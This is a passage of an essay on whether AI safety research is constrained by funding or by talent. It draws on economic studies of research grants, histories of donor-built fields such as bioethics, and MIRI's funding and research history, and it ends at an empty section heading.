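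By 2021, funders generally said that they could pay for every project they found promising and have money left over, but that they lacked people and projects. One writer, however, argued in a 2021 discussion that there were enough talented people but too few places to train them, too few research groups to employ them and too few ways for funders to judge them. Not every lab felt well funded, either. A researcher at a university said that safety groups there had no large computing clusters or research engineers, and that projects more than a year old were waiting for somebody to carry them out.

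In 2022 the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave money away quickly and with a low bar, which drew in many new people and projects. FTX collapsed that November, and some of the promised grants never arrived. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported in July 2023 that the shortage had shifted within a month or two from promising projects to money. One funding round had received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, could no longer afford every grant it wanted to make. The post rests mostly on word of mouth and leaves open whether the change would last.

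Even then, more than one thing was in short supply. Staff at Open Philanthropy had told one commenter that their problem was a lack of qualified grantmakers. Another commenter's figures help explain how both accounts could be true. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 grants for AI safety, averaging about $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging about $38,000. A large grant to a known organisation may take no more work to assess than a small grant to a stranger, so a funder short of staff will favour the organisation. The stranger then can't get funding even though the largest funder still has money. Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar for grants after FTX collapsed, which it would have had less reason to do if its money were unlimited.

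More recent claims are split in the same way. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, argued that the field needed more than a thousand times as much money. In 2026 the complaint from inside the largest funder was again about grantmakers, and Resolution's founders, who had $160 million in backing, worried about finding experienced researchers. These people are answering different questions, since a grantmaker describes what would help most this year, while somebody who calls the field underfunded by a factor of a thousand is comparing current spending with what society ought to spend if the spending worked.

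### How much it would be worth spending

The second comparison comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the danger much as economists treat any other risk of death. People can consume their income or give up part of it to lower the chance of extinction. They should go on giving up income until the last dollar is worth as much to them as the safety it buys. If *s* is the share of income they give up, then at the best level

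s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of an average American's consumption. Jones assumes the risk is 1 per cent and cautiously guesses that effectiveness is 0.01. Multiplying these two numbers by 180 gives 1.8 per cent, so even on these assumptions it could be right to spend nearly 2 per cent of national income on reducing the risk. This calculation includes only people alive today, and concern for future generations would raise the figure.

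The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with the assumptions that no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk and that spending one year's national income would remove a quarter of it. In the model, the danger comes once, after ten years. Jones finds that the best course is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of national income in response to Covid-19, which carried a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent.

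But the best share depends heavily on how effective spending is. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the share would fall to 5.9 per cent. Jones also gives a rough rule that nothing should be spent if the product of three numbers is below one: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's national income would remove, the number of years available, and what removing that risk is worth to people, in years of income. With his main assumptions, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and nothing should be spent. Above that threshold, very effective spending calls for a smaller share than moderately effective spending, because less money is needed to remove most of the removable risk. The best share is 12.5 per cent, for example, if a year's income would remove 80 per cent of that risk.

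Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent, and it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs, essentially those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. He had to choose the range for effectiveness himself, and he treated every value from useless to almost perfectly effective as equally likely. Somebody persuaded by the five claims above would think values near useless much more likely, and the model contains no evidence against that view.

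It also doesn't include any researchers, which matters at this scale. One per cent of American national income is about $290 billion a year. Suppose a field with a budget of $1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving alone plans to commit in 2026, suddenly got 290 times as much and spent it all on pay. By the elasticity formula, it would have 44 times as many researchers at 6.6 times the pay if *e* were 2. If *e* were 0.5, it would have 6.6 times as many researchers at 44 times the pay, or about $13 million each for people who used to earn $300,000. No formula this simple holds over such a range, but these results suggest that a society determined to spend Jones's sums would have to spend most of the money on something other than today's kind of researcher.

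Money meant to reduce AI risk might not go to research at all. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the task as moving money from the AI race into safety research. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari is less sure what the money would buy. He points out that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, whereas the nature of an investment against AI risk is not. He adds that most of the measures experts propose would affect the development of AI itself, which makes it hard to separate spending on safety from a decision to build AI more slowly. In the pandemic, Americans mostly gave up economic activity. If reducing the risk from AI worked the same way, much of the cost would be income lost by developing AI more slowly, not money paid to labs.

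## What studies of research funding in other sciences found

Jones had to guess how much spending would reduce the danger from AI, because nobody has measured it. In other sciences, economists have measured some of what money buys. Most of their evidence comes from American medical research, where one government agency has paid for much of the work for decades and has kept records of who applied. Funders choose scientists who were likely to do well anyway, so comparing those who got money with those who didn't would prove little. The better studies use natural experiments, in which an accident of history or a rule's cut-off separates otherwise similar people.

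### Bigger budgets and bigger salaries

Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the supply of researchers responds little to pay, much of a bigger budget would go to higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested for this using the Current Population Survey, a large US government household survey that records jobs and earnings. When the government spent more on research, scientists' pay rose significantly. The rise was largest in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the research. That contrast makes it more likely that the spending caused the pay rises, rather than a general boom.

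Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, the true effect is between two thirds and about three quarters of the usual estimate. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than if people already in the field pocketed the whole increase in spending. The comparison is also less reliable than a natural experiment, because governments choose when to spend, and an arms race may make physicists scarce for other reasons at the same time.

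Companies that get no government money also have to raise pay, and some of their research becomes too expensive to do. In AI safety, it is mostly the companies that raise pay for the donor-funded labs, because the donors are small beside the AI companies, whose salaries largely determine what a lab has to offer. A safety lab can also recruit juniors from the much larger number of machine-learning researchers, so the supply of juniors may respond to pay more than the supply of physicists did. There is no similar pool of people who have led safety research for years, so their number probably responds to pay less than Goolsbee found.

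### Just above and just below the line

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Reviewers score each standard grant application, and the NIH mostly funds those with the best scores, up to a cut-off set by its budget. Two applicants with almost the same score can therefore get different results, with one funded and the other not. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this cut-off to study all standard grant applications from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones.

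A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years. This was an increase of 7 per cent, which means that a typical applicant would have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

The effect of all NIH grants on medicine as a whole could be far larger than 7 per cent. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation for the small difference is that research funders compete, so a scientist who loses an NIH grant finds another source. If so, they were mostly comparing scientists who had NIH money with scientists who had money from elsewhere. The unsuccessful applicants resemble the 12 people in the invented lab who would have had a research job anyway. Whoever funded them then had less to spend on other scientists, and a comparison of applicants doesn't measure that loss.

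So the result supports a narrow version of the claim that money is not enough, namely that one more grant to an established scientist changes little in a field with many funders. It applies to a tenured professor with several sponsors, but applies poorly to a young safety researcher who depends on one or two foundations and will take a job at a technology company if those foundations reject the application.

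Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used the same method to study fellowships for recent doctoral graduates. A fellowship also led to about one extra publication in five years, but for these younger scientists that was a 20 per cent increase. Since a fellowship mainly pays one person's stipend for a few years, the extra paper cost far less than $1.7 million. This result is more encouraging than the previous one for a field that has to train its own researchers.

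Studies of young scientists in other countries give less reason for optimism. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for British awards, weighting them so that the two groups had similar characteristics. The groups did not differ significantly in papers or citations. The winners later brought in much more research money, though, possibly because later funders treat an award as proof of quality. If so, one funder's early decision can shape a whole career without improving the research, which is especially worrying in a field where funders find good work hard to recognise.

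*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that presidential grants to young medical scientists in Russia also had no detectable effect on articles or citations. Combining this result with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small positive effect. The author thought even this came from the natural progress of young scientists who already published a lot, rather than from the grants.

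These comparisons are weaker evidence than comparisons around a cut-off, because weighting can correct only for recorded differences. They also concern medicine, where a rejected young doctor can usually return to a hospital or university. In a new field, the main benefit of a grant may be keeping the person in the field, which paper counts measure poorly.

### The price of a new subject

AI safety donors often want to move established scientists into a subject they have never worked on. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what that costs, using NIH competitions for research on narrow topics such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each competition offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to the topic, then looked at who applied.

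*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that scientists overwhelmingly applied for funding when the topic was close to their existing work. Being among the closest 1 per cent had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness. More money also attracted more applicants, but it mattered much less than closeness to the topic.

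Myers compared how scientists responded to money and to distance, which let him put a price on distance. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), his own account of the research, puts the price of a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work at roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. Scientists quite often make changes of that size, so many of them must have their own reasons for doing so, and the $4 million is what it takes to move a scientist who has no such reason.

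Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

This result is the strongest support here for the claim that money alone is not enough, but Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. The price of getting biomedical scientists to change direction probably depends on how specialised they are. Someone who has spent 15 years building a laboratory around one kind of mouse has a lot to abandon. A machine-learning researcher who switches from making models more accurate to studying how they deceive people can keep using most of the same software, chips and skills,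 and a doctoral student has even less to give up. The price of moving people into AI safety is therefore likely to be lowest for beginners and highest for eminent professors, who could supply some of the leadership the field lacks.

The fading matters as much as the price. A professor who gets a three-year safety grant may work on safety for three years and then return to an older interest. Someone who has left a university post to join a safety lab has fewer reasons to go back, an argument for labs that their advocates could make more often. A cheaper remedy might be a grant that pays scientists to learn a new subject without promising papers, but Myers knew of no major funder that offered one.

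### Losing people and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the value of scientists and facilities by studying two losses at German universities. The Nazi government drove out Jewish scientists from 1933, and Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War. Some departments lost far more scientists than others, and the bomb damage was also very uneven.

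Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations. If output follows a bell curve, that would move a department from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move the same department to about the 48th. The loss of scientists still reduced output in the long run, after the effect of losing facilities had disappeared. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most damage, perhaps because they attract other good scientists.

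This supports the claim fairly strongly, since money can replace a building in a few years but did not restore the strength of those departments. It also gives more reason to worry about labs that hire senior people away from small groups, since paying for a replacement may not repair the damage.

But the dismissals removed scientists who had already proved themselves, whereas a donor who enlarges a lab by 10 per cent will mostly hire people who haven't. Science has also come to depend more on expensive equipment since the 1930s, and a safety researcher may be unable to do the work at all without access to a capable model.

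A new study weakens the contrast between people and equipment. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) collected about 100 fires, floods, break-ins and other mishaps at research institutions in Europe and North America, excluding cases in which anyone was hurt or killed. They matched each head of an affected laboratory with a similar scientist elsewhere, for a total of 488 people. The affected scientists' publications fell by 16 per cent on average and showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. Their output of papers in the top 5 per cent for quality fell about twice as much as their output of papers in the bottom half.

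Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again had at most two bad years, but those who lost instruments or materials they had made themselves were often set back permanently. In 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did damage the university put at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Losing specialised equipment did less lasting harm in older laboratories, whose heads were more likely to change direction and recover. Some heads of very old laboratories published more after losing ordinary equipment, presumably because they got newer machines.

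Baruffaldi and Gaessler reconcile their result with Waldinger's by noting that he studied whole departments, which can renovate or hire new scientists, while they followed individuals. Both results fit the idea that money quickly buys whatever is for sale, while other knowledge and research materials take skilled people years to build up. A safety lab can rent computing power in an afternoon, but it has to build its own tests and research tools. AI safety has an advantage over biology because a lab can give away copies of its software and keep the original. Money spent on good shared tools could save later labs some of the years of work that each biologist has to do alone.

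### Long grants and freedom to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, funds biomedical scientists instead of specific projects, lets them change direction, and is patient when early work fails. A standard NIH grant is shorter, pays for a plan that reviewers have approved, and is hard to renew if the plan doesn't work out. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether this difference affects what scientists produce.

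"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and worked under ordinary NIH terms. It estimated that, after adjusting for differences between the groups, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39 per cent, and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The Hughes scientists also explored newer topics and had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before the appointment. An increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect from people taking bigger risks. If Hughes had merely picked better scientists, they should have had fewer flops.

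The researchers told MIT News that they wanted people to discuss how to manage research money as well as how much to spend. Their result suggests that the same budget can buy different research depending on the conditions attached to it. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of those conditions, because a Hughes appointment also brings generous funding and prestige, and Hughes may have spotted promise that the prizes didn't reflect.

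Hughes's approach is harder to copy in a young field. Hughes chose from people with long records in an established science, where colleagues could say with some confidence who was outstanding. A safety funder choosing among people two years out of university has much less evidence to judge them by. Giving researchers freedom to fail is also riskier when nobody can tell a bold failure from wasted time.

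Long grants may not make junior researchers bolder either. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Researchers without a secure job presumably still need results before their next application, however long the grant. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests that competition for money causes much of the rush in science. People may behave differently with real grants. But if their answers do predict behavior, a safety lab that gets a five-year grant and employs its staff on one-year contracts is losing much of the benefit.

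Choosing the right people may matter even more than the terms. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), Bertolotti, Myers and Tham used a survey of researchers and an economic model to estimate how productive different scientists are. They found that a few researchers are far more productive than the rest. They estimated that dividing the existing budget better could be worth billions of dollars, and that new ways of spotting talented scientists would bring large gains. These estimates come from a model rather than an actual reallocation, so they are less certain than a difference measured at a funding cut-off. The findings still support funders who would rather pay for better selection than for more grants, and they fit the complaint that AI safety has too few people who can judge proposals.

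### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

These studies all concern individual scientists or departments. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the whole NIH budget, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion a year, which is closer to the position of AI safety. Universities built laboratories, hired staff and took on more students. After 2003 the budget grew more slowly than inflation. By 2006 the agency was receiving nearly twice as many applications as in 1998, and an applicant's chance of success had fallen from about 30 per cent to about 20 per cent.

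Part of the squeeze came from money already committed to earlier grants. Suppose every grant lasts four years and costs the same each year. If the budget grows by 15 per cent a year, which doubles it in five years, about 30 per cent of each year's budget is available for new grants, and the rest goes to grants from earlier years. If growth then stops, the only money for new grants comes from grants that have just ended, which began when the budget was much smaller. In the first flat year, only 20 per cent of the budget is available for new grants, so their number falls by a third even though the budget has not been cut.

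The other part was that scientists take a long time to train. A doctorate in biology and the temporary posts that follow can take a decade, so many people who entered during the boom were looking for their first large grant after it had ended. Spreading the same total over more years would have given universities time to train people and given students a better idea of their job prospects.

This history suggests that rapid growth can be wasteful even in a science with thousands of senior people to supervise newcomers. It doesn't show how much good research the extra money bought, because there was no comparable agency whose budget stayed the same. AI safety is now growing faster, with Coefficient Giving's commitments set to rise almost threefold in one year, and it has far fewer supervisors. A foundation can keep existing grants from using up its later budgets by setting aside the full cost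 of each grant when it awards it. But researchers trained on its first round of grants will still need a second. Medical researchers knew that Congress would give the NIH another budget the next year, whereas AI safety researchers have few other places to apply if one or two donors change their minds.

### How donors started new fields

Economists studied biomedical research when it was already a huge enterprise. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had earlier run MIRI, looked instead at how young fields grow in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and seven other fields or movements more quickly: cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. Open Philanthropy drew on this work in explaining its grant to the Berkeley centre.

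His main conclusion is that most of the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, have been tried and often work, which is encouraging for donors. Founding academic centres clearly played a part in three of his eight cases: bioethics, geriatrics and the conservative legal movement.

Bioethics is the most encouraging case for donors. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, organised workshops and started the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. People it hired early on wrote one of the field's standard textbooks and the Belmont Report, an influential statement of the ethics of research on human beings. In 1972, none of the 94 American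 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders achieved this with $10 million to $20 million.

But the money arrived at a lucky time, when new treatments such as heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments had created a demand for ethical advice. American doctors' organisations mostly declined to give any, so courts and government commissions that needed experts turned to bioethicists. European countries had the same new treatments, but doctors there kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists remained secondary. This comparison suggests that the American centres succeeded partly because they had little competition. AI safety has more, since the companies that build AI have their own safety teams and their own views about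 what is safe.

Law and economics, the most successful part of the conservative legal movement, had different advantages. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, persistently raised money for seminars, fellowships and the first law-school centre on the subject. By 1990, 40 per cent of American federal judges had attended one of his courses. The field also had plenty of easy problems, because economists had hardly looked at many areas of law. One early scholar recalled taking an article from first idea to acceptance by a major journal in four days. Once the field had some standing, the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes or whole centres at leading law schools, and other schools felt they had to keep up. Conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics between 1985 and 1989.

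The rest of the conservative legal movement is close to a test of what money achieves without a good plan. Donors spent millions of dollars on a first generation of law firms meant to bring conservative cases. The firms were organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their principles when state intervention suited them. Few won important cases. In 1980 a report for one of the foundations explained what had gone wrong, and many donors moved their money to new organisations with a different approach. Two of these, founded in 1989 and 1991, took several significant cases to the Supreme Court. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on here, concluded that change came mainly from new organisations and seldom from existing ones. His conclusion favours founding new labs, but it comes from legal campaigning and may not hold for scientific research.

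Geriatrics needed much more money than bioethics. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for centres, doctoral students, training and new teaching materials. It also worked with grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, to give medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Some grants disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. Geriatrics already had textbooks, journals, professional societies and plenty of patients when Hartford arrived. Bioethics may have changed medicine just as much on a small fraction of the budget, so budget size is a poor guide to results.

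Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom, both grew very slowly despite decades of philanthropic support. One reason may be that their ideas don't work. Muehlhauser suspects that bad relations with scientists in neighbouring fields also did harm. Advocates sought publicity before doing much technical work, and they dismissed the established experts they needed to recruit. Cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, responded by keeping cryonicists out of their professional society. Muehlhauser stresses that he is very unsure how much this mattered, but it is a plausible warning for a safety lab that wants to hire machine-learning researchers while telling the public that such researchers are reckless.

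These cases suggest that money can create a field but seldom does so alone. The successful fields in which donors funded centres had problems that people could make progress on and somebody who wanted the results, and two of them also had an opening that no rival had filled. AI safety seems to have plenty of problems to work on and, lately, people who want answers. Its shortage of senior researchers doesn't rule out success, because bioethics began with almost none and borrowed theologians and philosophers. But theologians could start advising doctors fairly quickly, and their advice was hard to prove wrong. AI safety results have to work on real machines, so the field may not be able to borrow its first researchers from other disciplines in the same way.

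### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Muehlhauser says that the obvious methods "often work", but his cases can't show how likely they are to work for the next donor. He looked for candidates partly in collections of philanthropic success stories, and he preferred fields that resembled AI safety and had good written histories. Fields that grew are much more likely to have such histories, because they produce professors, archives and anniversaries.

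Suppose donors tried to start 100 fields, and ten of them grew. Suppose also that historians wrote about nine of those ten, but only three of the 90 that failed. A reader of the published histories would find 12 fields, nine of them successful, and might conclude that donors succeed three times out of four, when the true rate is one in ten.

The same gap makes it hard to learn which methods work. If seven of the ten successful fields had an academic centre, that would be a reason to found one only if a smaller share of the failures had one. If 63 of the 90 failures had one too, the share would be 70 per cent in both groups, and the centre would have made no difference. Including cryonics and nanotechnology helps a little, since they show that a field can have loyal donors and stay small. But two failures chosen because they were interesting and well documented can't represent all the forgotten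 ones.

Success in these histories also means growth and influence, which is different from being right. People still argue about whether bioethics made medicine better. A safety field could likewise gain professors, journals and government advisers without making any AI system safer. Even where a field grew and did good, the donors may have added little. Muehlhauser's impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but he says it is hard to know. Environmentalism grew enormously with ordinary members doing much of the work.

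To calculate a success rate, researchers would need a list of attempts drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as every new research centre that a group of foundations funded in the 1980s. They could then find out what became of each one, including those that closed after three years and left only an entry in an annual report. Jacob and Lefgren could estimate the effect of a grant because the NIH had kept the applications it rejected. Foundations would have to open their files on rejected proposals and failed centres before anyone could do the same for new fields.

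## Case histories of early nonprofit and university institutes

Among the few safety labs old enough to have a history, the best documented are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Each had a leader who worried about AI before that concern was widely respected, and each eventually had millions of dollars to spend. MIRI has since given up most of its research, Oxford closed its institute in 2024, and the Berkeley centre turned out roughly as its main donor had hoped.

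### MIRI and its early critics

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported MIRI (then named the Singularity Institute). Dario Amodei joined the call, ten years before Anthropic existed. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited record of the call and the emails that followed.

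Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn named none. He said he knew little about its research and thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI system if it behaved unexpectedly. He said more money might let the institute search for answers on a larger scale, but it seemed to have "enough funding for what they're doing now". He also thought the world needed many more such groups, and could count only two to five.

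Those views are compatible, since a lab may be unable to use more money while the field badly needs more labs. In that case, money helps only if someone is ready to found one. The amount this lab could use was also very small, since its whole 2009 budget was $541,080.

Karnofsky compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. As a test, he suggested that if the staff had unusual insight into intelligence, they should be able to make something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. Tallinn answered that somebody looking for the cure to a fatal disease doesn't ask whether the cure has other uses. This is a fair defence of the goal, but Karnofsky wanted evidence that the staff could reach it. He saw few technical credentials among them, and Tallinn could only vouch, as a programmer, that they were very intelligent.

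Amodei thought the institute's concept of "friendly" AI was so vague that it would probably not apply to whatever happened, and he suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon change everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google. Amodei was right, because large neural networks, many of them built by such companies, came to dominate the field within a few years, and much of MIRI's later mathematics hardly applied to them.

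A year after the call, Karnofsky (2012) told donors that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than giving. Part of his case was a technical objection to the institute's plan, which was to work out a safe goal for a superhuman AI before anyone switched one on. He put the chance of catastrophe from such an AI above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the argument, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred what he called "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps, calculating and displaying options but leaving people to act. He complained that the institute had hardly considered it.

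He was just as worried about the organisation. It published little for its size, and its main staff seemed to spend their time on forum posts and training people to be more rational. When Karnofsky (2011) asked the staff to list everything the institute was doing, their list began with a plan for a panel of experts on subjects such as diet. In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

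Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently taken charge of the Singularity Institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and largely accepted its criticisms. He said they were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments on the post, he described how the institute was improving. Some of the repairs had begun before he arrived. A colleague hired in December 2009 was largely responsible for consolidating the bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. Muehlhauser had no management experience, so he read expert advice, asked people who had solved the same problem, and did what they told him. When he phoned the institute's official advisers, most of them said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

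Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, disagreed about how much the improvements depended on money. Yudkowsky said they could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that he had never been able to run the organisation himself, and neither had the people he had hoped would run it. He said the institute had lasted long enough to find Muehlhauser only because it had enough money to take risks, such as paying him to stay on before anyone knew he would become director.

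Both of them seem to be right. Good management cost little once the institute had someone competent, but it took 11 years of donations before the institute came across him. The donations helped by keeping it running until it got lucky, though a donor in 2005 could hardly have known how long that would take.

### An outside review of MIRI's papers

In 2013 the institute took its present name and made technical research its main work. It concentrated on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of systems that reason about the world and themselves. One problem was how to assign a sensible probability to a mathematical statement that a computer has no time to prove. Another was how a system can reliably reason about computations like its own.

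Three years later, Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI and examined its research unusually thoroughly. It asked for MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. MIRI sent five results, four of them written up as papers. Open Philanthropy sent each paper to two of its four technical advisers: Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. One staff member at the foundation spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plan, and everyone involved at the foundation then met the advisers for a day.

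The reviewers generally found the work difficult but unimpressive, except for one paper that a reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The foundation would expect the results, taken together, from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for about one to three years. At its 2015 rate of spending, MIRI would have spent about $2.5 million in 18 months. That money paid for much besides these five results, so the comparison is harsh, but MIRI would have to have done a good deal of unseen work for its output to match its spending.

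The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to very powerful AI within 20 years. AI has since developed in much that way, so this criticism has held up better than MIRI's plan.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its staff. The prediction came true, but because it applied in either case, it doesn't help determine whether MIRI had made progress. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers and had thought about such problems the longest. He may have seen something the others missed, or people who spend years on a subject may tend to think well of it.

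The foundation decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It made the grant because it thought its judgment of the research might be wrong, wanted the field to include people who think differently, and valued what MIRI had done before 2013. MIRI had written about the danger at length since 2001, when very few others did, and had inspired researchers who went on to do useful work elsewhere. But the foundation also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

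Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI generally wasn't drawing researchers away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI companies. Most of MIRI's staff would therefore be like the eight people the invented lab added to the field. Judging MIRI by headcount would make it look like excellent value, which is a good reason not to rely on that measure.

Nate Soares, by then MIRI's director, said he would stop raising funds once the institute had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years' spending in reserve. The annual budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and operations staff. Anything more would go into prizes for solving open problems, so he evidently didn't think he could turn unlimited money into good researchers.

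### Private research, and its failure

Donors soon gave MIRI more than that. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017), and Good Ventures records a further $2,652,500 over two years. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that MIRI was now looking for a new way to build AI as an alternative to gradient descent, which improves a neural network through many small corrections. MIRI planned to build software to test its ideas and hoped that the resulting AI systems would be much easier to understand and control.

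The new plan also seemed to solve MIRI's recruitment problem. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute. If he was right, a shortage of suitable people no longer limited MIRI, and it could grow with its budget. It planned to hire ten new research staff over 2018 and 2019, but had gained only two when it reported on its hiring during 2018.

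Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. He feared that a real advance in understanding might help other people build dangerous AI. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they said they thought more freely in closed meetings. Writing for outsiders also took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit.

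He openly acknowledged that privacy would make it harder to attract and judge recruits, get useful criticism, and raise money from donors who couldn't see what they were paying for. MIRI could now accept these drawbacks partly because it was less short of money. A lab that needs money has to keep showing its work to potential donors. The extra funding made it easier for MIRI to stop, which no donor is likely to have wanted, and MIRI already had few ways of finding out that it was wrong.

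In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Some staff left. Soares didn't know whether they had carried out the research badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't help decide between these explanations because they hadn't seen the work.

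But MIRI did stop its main project, and publicly admitted that it was failing. Many labs would have continued for years, and a lab that had to impress donors every winter might have found the failure harder to admit. Keeping the research private shielded MIRI from outside criticism, but it may also have made the project easier to abandon.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $541,080 (budget) | Building a community and publicising the danger |
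| 2015 | $1.65 million | Published mathematics |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Private research, which MIRI gave up that year |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Public communication and policy |

MIRI spent more in 2020 than in any previous year (MIRI 2024), and more than four times what it spent in 2015. The increase did not produce the results MIRI wanted, although the research might have failed just as badly on a smaller budget. Some of the money also supported people who did well later. Evan Hubinger, who wrote a widely read comparison of 11 proposals for safe AI while at MIRI in 2020, went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris to run Redwood Research.

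### From research to warnings

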